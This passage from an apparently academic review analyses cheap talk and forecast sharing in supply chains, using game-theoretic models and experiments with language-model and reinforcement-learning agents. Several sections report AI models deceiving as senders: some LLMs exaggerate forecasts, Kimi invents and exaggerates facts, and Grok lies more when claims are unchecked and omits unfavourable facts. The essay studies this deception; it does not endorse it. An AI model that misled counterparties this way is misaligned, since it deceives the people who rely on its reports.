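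In the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, by contrast, language models usually added their bias to the state. The prompts may explain the difference. The benchmark's prompts pointed to the state plus the bias, while the most obvious number to send in the forecast experiment was the forecast itself. If so, Qwen-72B, which told the truth, might have exaggerated if the same game had been described differently. The two studies also used different models, so the prompts may not be the whole reason.

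The GPT models' behavior is harder to interpret. When two of GPT-4's forecasts were 300 units apart, its reports were only about 118 units apart on average. It may have exaggerated low forecasts more than high ones, as people did, or its reports may have been noisy. If there was little noise, a calibrated supplier could still have inferred the forecasts from the reports and changed its capacity by about 2.5 units for every unit of difference between reports. GPT-4's suppliers changed theirs by 0.23 units.

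### How suppliers used the reports

Without any information about the forecast, the supplier should build about 159 units, which earns it 1,717 a round on average. If it knows the exact forecast, it should build 45 units fewer than expected demand, which earns it 2,850.

As a supplier, Llama-3B gained little or nothing from the reports it received. A difference of 300 units between two reports changed the capacity it built by only 6 units, and it often built less than the 159 units that would be best with no information. The reports it sent as a manufacturer were noisy but contained information about demand, so communication failed mainly because the supplier didn't use them.

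Qwen-72B's suppliers, by contrast, often built more capacity than a supplier should even if it trusts the report completely. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to the reports. The model may instead have treated the report as true but chosen the wrong capacity for it. A supplier that matched its capacity to the reported demand would build 45 units too many and lose about 506 a round, even if every report was true. Özer, Zheng and Ren ran a control task in which people received computer forecasts they knew to be truthful. The same task could separate these two causes in language models too.

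A model's capacity choices can rise with the reports and still be far from people's choices. Llama-8B's choices showed this positive relationship, but they differed from people's by about 254 units on average. Zhang and colleagues measured this difference by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average gap after sorting both sets of choices. Similarly, a sender whose reports resemble people's isn't necessarily informative. The overall spread of Llama-3B's reports was closer to that of people's reports than GPT-4's was, but GPT-4's reports followed its forecasts more closely.

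Zhang and colleagues also had Llama-70B write out its reasoning before each decision. It often settled on one quantity and cited uncertain demand as the reason for repeating it. A supplier that keeps repeating one quantity can't respond to new reports.

None of the eleven models was a reasoning model, and all are now far behind the newest models. The payoffs were the same in every run, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have revealed more if the two firms' interests had been closer.

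### A factory that can reveal, invent or withhold its stock level

In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) did change the agents' interests. Their agents were neural networks that learn from rewards, not language models. A factory sells to a retailer, which sells to customers. Customers want about 10 units a day when demand is high and about 2 when it is low. The factory has room for 59 units, and each day it can report its true stock, a random figure between zero and its capacity, or nothing. In some runs Wang and colleagues fixed this choice in advance, and in others the factory chose for itself.

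The factory earns 6 on every unit the retailer orders, so it benefits from large orders as long as it can fill them. The retailer buys and sells each unit for 6, so it can't profit from trade and mostly tries to avoid running out. The retailer loses 140 for each unit of unmet demand, and the factory loses 70 for each unit it can't deliver.

Under selfish rewards, each agent's reward depends only on its own result. Under partly shared rewards, the factory also loses 20 for each unit the retailer is short, and the retailer loses 10 for each unit the factory is short. Wang and colleagues removed these extra penalties before comparing the results. They trained the agents for 60,000 simulated days and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average rewards.

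| Demand | Rewards | Agent | No report | True stock | Random figure | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Selfish | Factory | 1,696 | 1,693 | 1,711 | 1,672 |
| High | Selfish | Retailer | −373 | −376 | −376 | −361 |
| High | Partly shared | Factory | 1,653 | 1,636 | 1,719 | 1,651 |
| High | Partly shared | Retailer | −391 | −440 | −407 | −363 |
| Low | Selfish | Factory | 43 | 72 | −6 | 46 |
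| Low | Selfish | Retailer | −95 | −191 | −139 | −174 |
| Low | Partly shared | Factory | 5 | 110 | −10 | 34 |
| Low | Partly shared | Retailer | 3 | −88 | −135 | −89 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that truthful reporting is the best policy when demand is low, because it improves the factory's result by 158% and the retailer's by 7.5%. But these percentages compare truthful reports under partly shared rewards with no reports under selfish rewards, so they combine the effect of truthful reporting with the effect of sharing rewards. The next table separates the two effects.

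| Change, when demand is low | Factory | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly shared rewards replace selfish ones, still without reports | −38 | +98 | +60 |
| The factory then starts to report its true stock | +105 | −91 | +14 |
| Both changes together | +67 | +7 | +74 |

The retailer's small gain comes entirely from the change in rewards. Truthful reports made the retailer worse off under both reward schemes, while the factory gained. Truthful reports raised the total slightly under partly shared rewards but lowered it by 67 under selfish rewards. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that truthful reporting helps both sides.

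Under selfish rewards, the retailer kept an average of 5.5 units in stock when it received truthful reports and 9 when it received none, and it ran out more often with the reports. It may have kept less in reserve because the reports showed that the factory had plenty. Although the retailer was free to ignore the reports, they could still hurt it because the factory in this simulation was learning too and could change its own behavior. The retailer may also have learned badly.

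### Is a random figure a lie?

The figure that Wang and colleagues call a lie is random and unrelated to the factory's real stock. It is almost always false, but it works more like babbling than deception, because a random figure can't push the retailer towards a particular decision. A factory that wanted to mislead the retailer would choose its figure deliberately, for example claiming plenty of stock if that led the retailer to order more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more strategic lie might benefit the factory more.

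A calibrated retailer would learn to ignore random figures and do about as well as it does without any report. When demand was low, the simulated retailer did much worse, with its result falling from −95 to −139 under selfish rewards and from 3 to −135 under partly shared ones. This suggests that it never fully learned to ignore the random figures, which also makes it harder to tell how much of the other differences in the table comes from poor learning.

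When demand was high, the factory did best by sending random figures, but under selfish rewards it did less than 1% better than when it sent nothing. With only ten repetitions, a difference this small could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that reports matter less when demand is high because both agents have to keep large stocks whatever figures they receive.

### What the factory chose for itself

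The runs in which the factory was free to choose what kind of report to send come closest to testing the closeness condition. The table shows how often it chose each kind and what share of the figures it sent were true.

| Demand | Rewards | True stock | No report | Random figure | True share of figures sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Selfish | 19.0% | 39.7% | 41.3% | 32% |
| High | Partly shared | 25.5% | 38.6% | 36.0% | 41% |
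| Low | Selfish | 29.2% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 42% |
| Low | Partly shared | 30.8% | 44.0% | 25.2% | 55% |

Once the factory bore some of the cost of the retailer's shortages, it sent fewer random figures at both levels of demand, as Crawford and Sobel's theory would suggest. When demand was low, though, the factory replaced most of the random figures with silence and told the truth hardly more often than before.

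The evidence is weak. The factory's use of each kind of report was never far from a third of the time, which is what you would expect from an agent that had learned nothing and chose at random. There were only two reward schemes, and nobody has worked out how large the bias is under either. The extra penalties also cover only the other agent's shortages, so the factory still benefits when the retailer orders more than it needs.

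In all four cases, the factory earned less when it chose freely than under its best fixed policy. With low demand and partly shared rewards, for example, it earned 34 when it chose freely and 110 when it had to tell the truth. Wang and colleagues compare its changeable behavior to the "madman strategy" in bargaining, in which one side acts irrationally to confuse the other. They conclude that the agents find it hard to learn the best policy.

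Besides poor learning, another possible explanation is that truthful sharing, which gives the best results when it is enforced, may not be an equilibrium when the factory is free to change its policy. When Wang and colleagues forced the factory to tell the truth, the retailer could learn to rely on every figure it received, much as it could if the factory had committed itself in advance. A factory that chooses freely can't give the retailer this assurance. The retailer can't tell a random figure from a true one, and because the simulation represents silence by a zero, it can't tell silence from an empty warehouse either.

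### Experiments that impose transparency

Several studies of language models in supply chains report that sharing information helps, but their agents never decide whether to share. Most of the studies use the beer game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next firm up the chain. Orders and deliveries take time, and each player normally sees only its own stock and the orders it receives. Small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

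In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had four language models play the game 32 times, for 20 rounds each. The agents could see every firm's stock and unfilled orders in some games but not in others. Each agent aimed to minimize its own costs. The table gives the average total cost when the same model played all four firms.

| Model | Without shared information | With shared information | Reduction |
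|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 27% |

Orders also became steadier with all four models. But Jiang and colleagues told the agents with the extra information to use it to make globally optimal decisions, and told the agents without it to rely only on their local situation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instruction to think about the whole chain.

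The instruction also makes another finding harder to interpret. Without shared information, replacing one of the three upstream agents with a stronger model lowered that agent's costs but raised the total for the chain. With shared information this no longer happened, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that sharing aligned the agents' incentives. However, each agent still paid only its own costs, so its incentives were the same as before, although its information and the instructions in its prompt had changed.

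In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), some of the same researchers let only two neighboring firms see each other's information, which worked about as well as full transparency. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) also imposed sharing, by showing each firm the stock, unfilled orders and delivery times of the firm directly above it.

Even accurate information doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues also ran the beer game, with the goal of minimizing the whole team's costs, and found that sharing inventory information significantly steadied the orders of only two of their eleven models. With GPT-4, the retailer and wholesaler ordered more steadily, but the distributor and factory did not. Zhang and colleagues counted only results significant at the 1% level, which partly explains the contrast with the newer experiment. Only one of the four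 models in the table above would have met that standard on the same statistical test.

These experiments measure how much information helps agents that receive it automatically and know it is true. They can't show whether an agent would provide it. In the version where each firm pays only its own costs, a retailer benefits if the wholesaler keeps plenty of stock, because the wholesaler pays to store it. If the retailer could report its unfilled orders, it might exaggerate them for the same reason that a buyer exaggerates its forecast.

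### Agents that negotiate for real companies

Companies already use AI agents to deal with other firms, mainly to negotiate purchases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that the companies Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for large buyers such as Boeing and BP.

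Liang and Xu studied 9,840 simulated negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew its demand. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a payment, so a buyer with strong demand had a reason to understate it, just as it would if a supplier set its price after hearing the buyer's forecast.

The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took three rounds on average, while equilibrium theory predicts 1.25. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest group never did. A receiver's competence therefore matters in bargaining, as it did for the suppliers that misused forecasts.

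Liang and Xu also ran negotiations in which the agents could exchange only numerical offers. Removing the text raised the buyer's share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played both sides, but shifted the split toward the seller with Google's stronger models. The text therefore affected the outcome. However, Liang and Xu measured how the agents divided the gains, not whether the buyers told the truth about demand. These negotiations also aren't pure cheap talk, because an accepted offer is binding, unlike a forecast.

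Fujitsu (2025) announced a technology that links the AI agents of different companies in a supply chain, with field trials at the drug maker Rohto Pharmaceutical from January 2026. In a first trial on a virtual supply chain, Fujitsu found that the agents could cut transport costs by up to 30%. Larger trials that simulate real conditions are due to continue until March 2027.

ITDigest reports that Fujitsu's agents coordinate by negotiating, without revealing their companies' sensitive data. This protects business secrets, but agents can still mislead each other. For example, only an agent's own company knows what a proposed delivery time would cost it, so the agent could reject a time that suits it in the hope of getting a better one. Savings in transport costs don't show how often agents do this.

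### A direct test of the closeness condition

Of these experiments, only the factory-and-retailer simulation both varies how much the agents' interests overlap and records what a sender chooses to report. The language-model version of the forecast-sharing experiment lets the sender misreport but keeps the conflict of interest fixed. The beer games don't vary the overlap or record what a sender chooses to report. Liang and Xu varied how patient the negotiators were and which models played them, but didn't record whether claims about demand became more accurate as interests moved closer.

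A small change to the forecast-sharing experiment, having the manufacturer pay part of the supplier's capacity cost, would give a much clearer answer. This table shows the resulting bias, calculated from the formula with the payoffs that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Manufacturer's share of capacity cost | Supplier's preferred capacity, relative to expected demand | Manufacturer's preferred capacity, relative to expected demand | Bias b |
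|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −45 | +75 or more | 0.40 or more |
| 10% | −33 | +39 | 0.24 |
| 15% | −27 | +21 | 0.16 |
| 20% | −21 | +3 | 0.08 |
| 25% | −15 | −15 | 0 |

A share of 0% reproduces the original experiment, and full revelation becomes possible at 25%. If a model reported its exact forecast at every share, its honesty would not depend on how close the two firms' interests were. If its reports instead became less informative as the share fell, researchers could compare the decline with the one Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

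## What makes reports reliable when interests differ?

Reports can be exact even when interests differ widely, but only if the exchange departs from cheap talk in some way. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender sends one free message about something nobody can check, and the receiver then decides for itself. Dropping any one of these assumptions can help. Partial ownership and shared rewards bring the two sides' preferences closer, but the remedies in this section work even if those preferences don't change.

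### Meeting again

Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent deal with each other every season, and the supplier's agent learns the true forecast when the season ends. It believes every report until it catches a lie, then ignores all later messages.

In the uniform-quadratic case, a truthful sender loses b² in each round. By claiming ω + b, it can get exactly the action it wants and avoid that loss for one round. After the lie, the receiver always chooses 1/2, which raises the sender's average loss by 1/12 in every later round, to b² + 1/12.

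How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. The future cost of a lie is (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)/12, so the sender tells the truth if

b² ≤ (1/12) × δ/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ 12b²/(1 + 12b²)

With a bias of 0.3, the smallest sufficient discount factor is 1.08/2.08, or about 0.52. In a single encounter, a sender with this bias can't convey any information.

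The discount factor δ also accounts for the chance that the relationship ends. If that is the only reason the agents discount the future, δ is the probability that they meet again, and δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further meetings. The condition is then that this number is at least 12b².

| Bias b | Best equilibrium in one encounter | Smallest δ for exact reports | Expected further meetings |
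|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 intervals | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2 intervals | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 2 intervals | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | Babbling | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | Babbling | 0.75 | 3 |

Repetition also helps under the simple wholesale contract, where a forecast made only once cannot influence the supplier. In the constructed example with a margin of 10 for each firm and a capacity cost of 4, the buyer gains at most 120 from an exaggerated forecast. Losing the supplier's trust costs the buyer about 151 in each later season, so a discount factor of 0.44 is enough to make exaggeration unprofitable.

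The threat fails, however, if both agents know which round is the last and the bias is 0.3, because they will babble in that round. The sender then has no trust to lose in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agents avoid this problem if they don't know which round will be the last.

Permanent silence also hurts the receiver, whose average squared error in the supply example rises from zero to 833. After a lie, both agents would gain by starting over, and a sender that expects this has less reason to be honest. A shorter punishment is more credible but deters less. With a bias of 30 units, one season of silence is never enough to deter a lie, because the buyer's agent gains 900 from the lie and loses only 833 from the silence. Two seasons are enough if δ is at least 0.65.

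### Building up trust and cashing it in

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a receiver that must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. Anyone can claim to be reliable, so a sender becomes credible only through a record of accurate and valuable information. Even a sender with opposed interests may therefore report accurately for a while. Sobel uses this to explain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and also describes when an agent gains by exploiting the trust it has built.

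A sender that is usually truthful can have reason to lie in a round with unusually high stakes. With a bias of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.8, a lie normally gains the sender 0.09 but reduces its payoff from later rounds by 0.33, so it tells the truth. If one round matters four times as much as usual, the gain rises to 0.36 and the sender lies. Multiplying every payoff by four wouldn't change the sender's incentives in a single encounter, but in a long relationship a receiver should be most careful when a decision matters much more than the decisions on which the sender built its record.

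Caring about reputation can also make a well-meaning sender less candid. An aligned buyer's agent may hold back a truly high forecast because a biased agent would also report a high one. Earlier work is divided on whether repetition restores honesty. *Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) cites a model with two types of sender in which truth-telling is not an equilibrium even if the game repeats forever. It also cites Phillip Stocken's model, in which a manager who would mislead an investor in a single encounter can be honest when they interact repeatedly.

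### What noisy demand does to detection

A supplier rarely learns what its customer really expected, because the later orders it sees depend on luck as well as on the forecast. Ren and colleagues use the example of American Airlines to show how hard it is to verify or enforce a forecast. In November 2004, the airline deferred 54 of the 56 Boeing aircraft it was due to receive between 2006 and 2010, at an estimated cost to Boeing of up to $2.7 billion.

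Suppose actual demand is normally distributed around the buyer's forecast, with a standard deviation of 40 units. A supplier that punishes the buyer whenever demand falls more than 60 units short of the report will punish an honest buyer in 7% of seasons. Over ten seasons, it will punish half of all honest buyers at least once. A buyer that always adds 20 units to its forecast is punished in 16% of seasons, so the supplier can hardly tell the two apart this way.

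Averaging the shortfall over many seasons works much better. Over 25 seasons, the average has a standard deviation of only 8 units. If the supplier punishes an average shortfall above 12 units, an honest buyer still has a 7% chance of failing, but over all 25 seasons instead of in each one. The buyer that adds 20 units has an 84% chance of failing.

Ren and colleagues build their equilibrium on this principle. In their model, demand is either high or low, only the buyer knows which, and the supplier sees only forecasts and orders. In a single deal the supplier ignores the forecast. In a long relationship it trusts every forecast during a review period and keeps a scorecard:

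- After a forecast of high demand, the buyer earns a point if it hasn't forecast high demand suspiciously often and its average order after such forecasts is large enough.
- After a forecast of low demand, it earns a point if its average order after such forecasts is small enough.
- If the score is too low at the end of the review, the supplier ignores forecasts for a fixed number of seasons and then starts a new review.

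The limit on how often the buyer may forecast high demand works even before any orders arrive. If high demand occurs in half of all seasons, an honest buyer has only a 2% chance of forecasting it in 18 or more of 25 seasons. A buyer could try to pass the other tests by ordering more than it can sell, but it would have to pay for the extra units. A buyer whose score is safely high might start to exaggerate, so the supplier ends a review early once the buyer no longer has a reason to be honest.

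Ren and colleagues prove that if the buyer is patient enough and the review is long and strict enough, the buyer always reports truthfully and the supplier builds the capacity that is best for the two firms together. Both firms must do at least as well with that capacity as they would without sharing forecasts. As the review gets longer, the chance of punishing an honest buyer approaches zero. A supplier that punished after a single bad season could also make the buyer honest, but it would sometimes punish by mistake and waste part of the gain.

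The method requires a stable relationship, and the supplier must spend effort on monitoring and accept delays. In industries where firms come and go quickly, the discount factor is low and forecasts are harder to trust. Companies such as Sun Microsystems and Toyota used long reviews to judge their suppliers, and Ren and colleagues suggest that suppliers could review customers' forecasts in the same way.

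Their model also leaves out small lies, because the buyer can forecast only high or low demand. In the example with 25 seasons, a buyer that added 2 units to every forecast would fail the test 11% of the time, compared with 7% for an honest buyer. So noisy demand makes small exaggerations much harder to detect than large ones.

In *Simple Relational Contracts to Motivate Capacity Investment*, Taylor and Plambeck (2007) describe the semiconductor equipment industry, where a forecast serves as an informal "soft" order. A supplier decides how much production to commit based on how credible it finds the buyer's promise. Ren and colleagues note that the buyer can promise either a price or a quantity, and that which is better for the buyer depends on production costs, capacity costs and the discount factor.

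### Language models that talk before each round

Several recent studies let language models exchange messages before each round of a repeated game. Both players know all the payoffs and neither has private information to report, so these studies test talk about intentions.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with and without messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. There, messages made Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all three languages. In a second game, the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and GPT-4o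 coordinated better without messages.

Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told the models that messages were not binding and should be read with caution. Even so, in most combinations of model and setting, the average cooperation rate changed more smoothly from round to round when the models could send a one-sentence message before each move.

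The larger study by Lorè and colleagues covered four games and about 19,000 pairs of players. The models changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages but only 18.9% with them. Average payoffs also rose with messages. But most of the effect came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which without messages switched back and forth in almost every round, even in games where one move was always better. The messages mainly reduced this switching, which has little to do with trust.

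A broken announcement is also much easier to detect than a false forecast, because the partner's next move reveals it. To test whether repetition prevents false reports, researchers would have to give one agent a private fact, reveal it after each round and vary the chance of another round. With a bias of 0.3 and squared losses, exact reports should become possible once that chance reaches 52%.

### Putting a price on the forecast

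Firms that can't rely on a long relationship can back their reports with money. Cachon and Lariviere (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, study a manufacturer that gives its supplier a demand forecast along with a contract that has to make the forecast credible. The supplier decides whether to accept the contract and, if it does, builds capacity. The manufacturer then receives a better forecast and places its final order.

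In the constructed example, expected demand is either 200 or 300 units, and actual demand can differ from it by up to 75. The buyer pays 20 for each unit and resells it at 30, and unsold units are worthless. A supplier that knows the expected demand builds 215 units when it is 200 and 315 when it is 300. A buyer that expects 200 would gain 120 by convincing the supplier that it expects 300.

Now suppose the supplier believes the higher forecast only if the buyer makes an advance purchase, a firm order for 168 units placed before the supplier builds. A buyer expecting to sell 200 units may sell as few as 125, so the order would leave it with about 6 unsold units on average, at a cost of 123, and lying would no longer be profitable. A buyer that really expects to sell 300 always sells at least 225, so the order costs it nothing.

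A fixed payment to the supplier could serve the same purpose, as Ren and colleagues explain in their summary of Cachon and Lariviere's model. A buyer expecting 300 gains 730 if the supplier believes its forecast. This buyer would therefore benefit from making any payment between 120 and 730, while the other buyer would not.

Proving that a high forecast is true becomes costly when the possible forecasts are close together. If the higher forecast were 210 instead of 300, the buyer would have to place a firm order for about 149 units to prove it. A buyer expecting 210 may sell as few as 135, so it would lose about 13 on average by placing that order.

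*Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* compares advance purchases with capacity reservations, where the buyer pays a fee for the capacity it wants the supplier to hold. The buyer signals its forecast by purchasing in advance. In a reservation contract, the supplier sets the fees so that the buyer's choice of capacity reveals its forecast.

The simplest version is a flat fee. Suppose expected demand can again be anything from 100 to 400, and the supplier charges 2 for each unit reserved. The buyer earns 10 on each unit sold, so it reserves capacity until the chance of needing another unit falls to 20%. Whatever its forecast, it reserves 45 units more than expected demand, so the supplier can subtract 45 to get the exact forecast. If a buyer expecting demand of 200 reserved 445 units instead of 245, it would pay 400 more in fees and earn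 only 30 more from sales.

A fee of 2 also leads to the capacity that maximizes the firms' combined profit, because their margins are equal and the fee makes each firm bear half the capacity cost. But the buyer may not want this contract, because it earns 1,880 on average under it, compared with 2,229 when the supplier ignores its forecasts and bears the whole cost. The supplier's average profit rises from 1,109 to 1,880, so it could pay the buyer a fixed sum between 349 and 771 for signing and leave both better off.

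Özer and Wei show that adding a suitable payback agreement to the advance purchase contract can also maximize combined profit. Which contract suits the firms depends on the risk-adjusted profit margin and on how much more the buyer knows than the supplier.

Contracts also have to be enforceable on the supplier's side. *Contracting to Assure Supply* distinguishes forced compliance, which leaves the supplier little choice of capacity once it accepts a contract, from voluntary compliance, which leaves it considerable freedom. A buyer that pays for capacity it can't inspect has to consider whether the supplier will build it. Ren and colleagues add that most firms still use simple prices per unit, possibly because complex contracts are expensive to administer.

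Payments can make reports credible without a contract. In *Relational Communication* (2019), Kolotilin and Li add voluntary payments to a repeated version of Crawford and Sobel's game. The receiver never observes the state, so it can't catch a lie afterwards, but it can refuse to believe a claim that arrives without the matching payment.

With squared losses, the sender has no incentive to exaggerate if it must pay the receiver 2b times the state it claims. Raising the claim slightly above the truth reduces the sender's loss at a rate of 2b per unit, which the higher payment exactly cancels. The money goes to the receiver, so none is wasted, and the receiver can compensate the sender with a fixed sum in advance. Kolotilin and Li prove that payments can support full revelation even if neither side cares about the future.

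In Kolotilin and Li's model, the long relationship keeps the receiver from using what it learns against the sender. If that isn't possible in every state, the two may do better when the sender leaves some information out. Their example is an advocate of looser gun laws and a politician who follows public opinion. The advocate makes political contributions and does best to stay vague when deregulation is most unpopular, because exact information would push the politician furthest from what the advocate wants. With a constant bias, both sides' preferred actions respond equally to the state, so full revelation is best.

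### Evidence and silence

If the sender can prove its claim, even a sender that always wants a higher action may end up revealing everything it knows. Suppose the buyer's agent can show the supplier's agent its sales data or stay silent, but can't forge the data. Let x be the capacity that the supplier's agent builds after silence. Any buyer's agent with a forecast above x gets more capacity by proving its forecast. Only agents with forecasts of x or less stay silent, so their average forecast is below x, and the supplier's agent should build less. The same argument then applies to the lower capacity, and this process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when silence is taken to mean a forecast of zero, the lowest possible.

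Unravelling can occur however far the two sides' interests differ, but only if the receiver knows that the sender has evidence. Suppose all buyers' agents want as much capacity as possible, but a quarter of them have no sales data to show. The supplier's agent can't treat silence as proof of low demand, so it responds to silence by building 33 units. Every agent with data and a forecast below 33 then stays silent too. Even if only one agent in a hundred lacked data, forecasts below 9 would remain hidden.

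Buyers' agents may also withhold their forecasts when proving them is burdensome. If every buyer's agent has data, but proving a forecast is as bad for the agent as losing 10 units of capacity, those with forecasts below 20 stay silent and the supplier's agent builds 10 units for each.

Often, only some of the claims a language model deals with can be checked. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game around such cases, based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and chooses which to mention. It gains when the receiver estimates some facts accurately and overestimates others, but each claim it makes slightly lowers its payoff. The receiver can make a limited number of checks, each of which lowers its own payoff, before it estimates all the facts. The sender incurs a penalty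 if a reliable check exposes a lie.

Five models played every role against one another, with 90 games for each pairing at each size. All five are small, fast or older models that are now well behind the best. The table shows their results as receivers in the games with 12 facts.

| Receiver | Accuracy of estimates | Cost of checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
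| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The receivers were about equally accurate, and their payoffs differed almost entirely because of how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini lost money because it checked far too much. Mahmud and colleagues then gave Grok a short guide, drawn from the most successful receivers, on which claims to check and how much to spend. With 24 facts, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, but with 12 facts its payoff rose by less than 1%.

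As a sender, GPT-4.1-mini never stated a false fact. It left out about half of the facts, weighted by importance, and earned an average of 0.47 in the smaller games. Kimi, which invented checkable facts and exaggerated uncheckable ones, earned the most at 0.53. Lying may therefore have raised Kimi's earnings slightly, but the two models differ in other ways too. In games with 24 facts, receivers caught Kimi's inventions more often, and Grok earned more than Kimi.

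Mahmud and colleagues also had Grok and GPT-5-mini play two altered versions of the game. In the cheap-talk version, claims were free and the receiver couldn't check anything, and Grok invented and exaggerated far more than in the original. In the other version, the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, and Grok mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavorable facts instead. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate in the cheap-talk version. The cheap-talk version removed both the checks and the cost of making claims, so it's unclear how much of the extra lying came from each change.

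Grok left out some facts, so disclosure did not fully unravel. GPT-5-mini's guesses about omitted facts were most pessimistic in the cheap-talk version and least pessimistic when every claim was guaranteed to be true. Unravelling requires the opposite, because silence is most suspicious when a sender could easily have proved good news. Grok had an innocent reason to omit facts, since claims normally cost something in this game, but a receiver that guesses charitably about missing facts also rewards a sender for hiding bad ones.

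### Letting the sender decide

If the receiver can commit to accepting the sender's choice, it loses b², which is less than it loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium whenever the bias b is below 1/4. At larger biases, cheap talk conveys nothing and the receiver loses 1/12, so delegating the choice is still better as long as b is below √(1/12), or about 0.289.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal prefers delegation over communication unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Sometimes the best choice is to delegate to an intermediary.

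The receiver can do better than under free delegation by capping the sender's choice. In the uniform-quadratic case, the best cap is 1 − b, which lowers the receiver's expected loss to b² − 4b³/3. With a bias of 10 units, the supplier's agent would let the buyer's agent choose any capacity up to 90, and the supplier's average squared error would be 87 instead of 100. With a cap, delegation beats babbling for any bias below 1/2.

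The supplier's agent has a reason to break its promise to build what the buyer's agent requests. When the buyer's agent asks for 50 units, the supplier's agent can tell that the forecast is 40 and would rather build 40. If the buyer's agent expects this, the request is cheap talk again. A contract or a program that carries out the request automatically can hold the supplier's agent to its promise.

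Delegation also works only if the sender doesn't want an unlimited amount. Under the simple wholesale contract, the buyer pays nothing for unused capacity. If it asked for only enough to meet the highest demand it could face, the supplier would earn 1,200 on average, more than the 1,109 it earns by ignoring forecasts. But the buyer loses nothing by always asking for 475 units, the most that any buyer could need, and the supplier would then earn only 600. A tiny fee per unit would stop the buyer from asking for more than it might use.

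### Noise and mediators

An unreliable channel can make cheap talk more informative. In the model in *Noisy Talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), the receiver has a small chance of getting a random message instead of the one sent. The receiver knows how likely this is but can't tell when it has happened.

Noise can help a buyer's agent with a bias of 30 units, which can't convey anything without it. If the supplier's agent took "low" to mean a forecast below 10, it would build 5 units in response, and a buyer's agent with any forecast above 0 would rather say "high" and get 55.

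Now suppose the agents use one particular message for "high" and treat every other message as "low". If the channel replaces 7.4% of messages with random ones, almost all of the replacements are read as "low". A supplier's agent that receives "low" therefore allows for the chance that "high" was sent, and builds 25 units instead of the 5 it would build if the channel were reliable. A buyer's agent with a forecast of 10 wants 40 units, so it is indifferent between the 25 built after "low" and the 55 built after "high". Agents with lower forecasts now prefer to report "low", and the supplier's average squared error falls from 833 to 708.

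*Noisy Talk* shows that, with squared losses and equally likely states, a small enough amount of noise can improve on the best noiseless equilibrium at almost every bias. A particular level of noise does as well as any communication device could. With a bias of 30 units, that level is about 13%, and it reduces the error to 700.

| Supplier's average squared error | Bias of 10 units | Bias of 30 units |
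|---|---|---|
| Best cheap-talk equilibrium | 308 | 833 |
| Cheap talk with the best noise | 300 | 700 |
| Buyer's agent decides freely | 100 | 900 |
| Buyer's agent decides up to the best cap | 87 | 540 |

Noise therefore adds little when the bias is small, and capped delegation does much better at both biases. Noise matters mainly when the receiver can't commit to following the sender's choice.

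A mediator can add the noise deliberately, by collecting the sender's report and passing on a recommendation to the receiver. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compare such mediators with arbitrators, whose recommendations the parties have agreed to follow. Both should hold back some of the information, but only mediators should add noise to it. Goltsman and colleagues also find that direct negotiation does as well as mediation only when the conflict between the parties is low.

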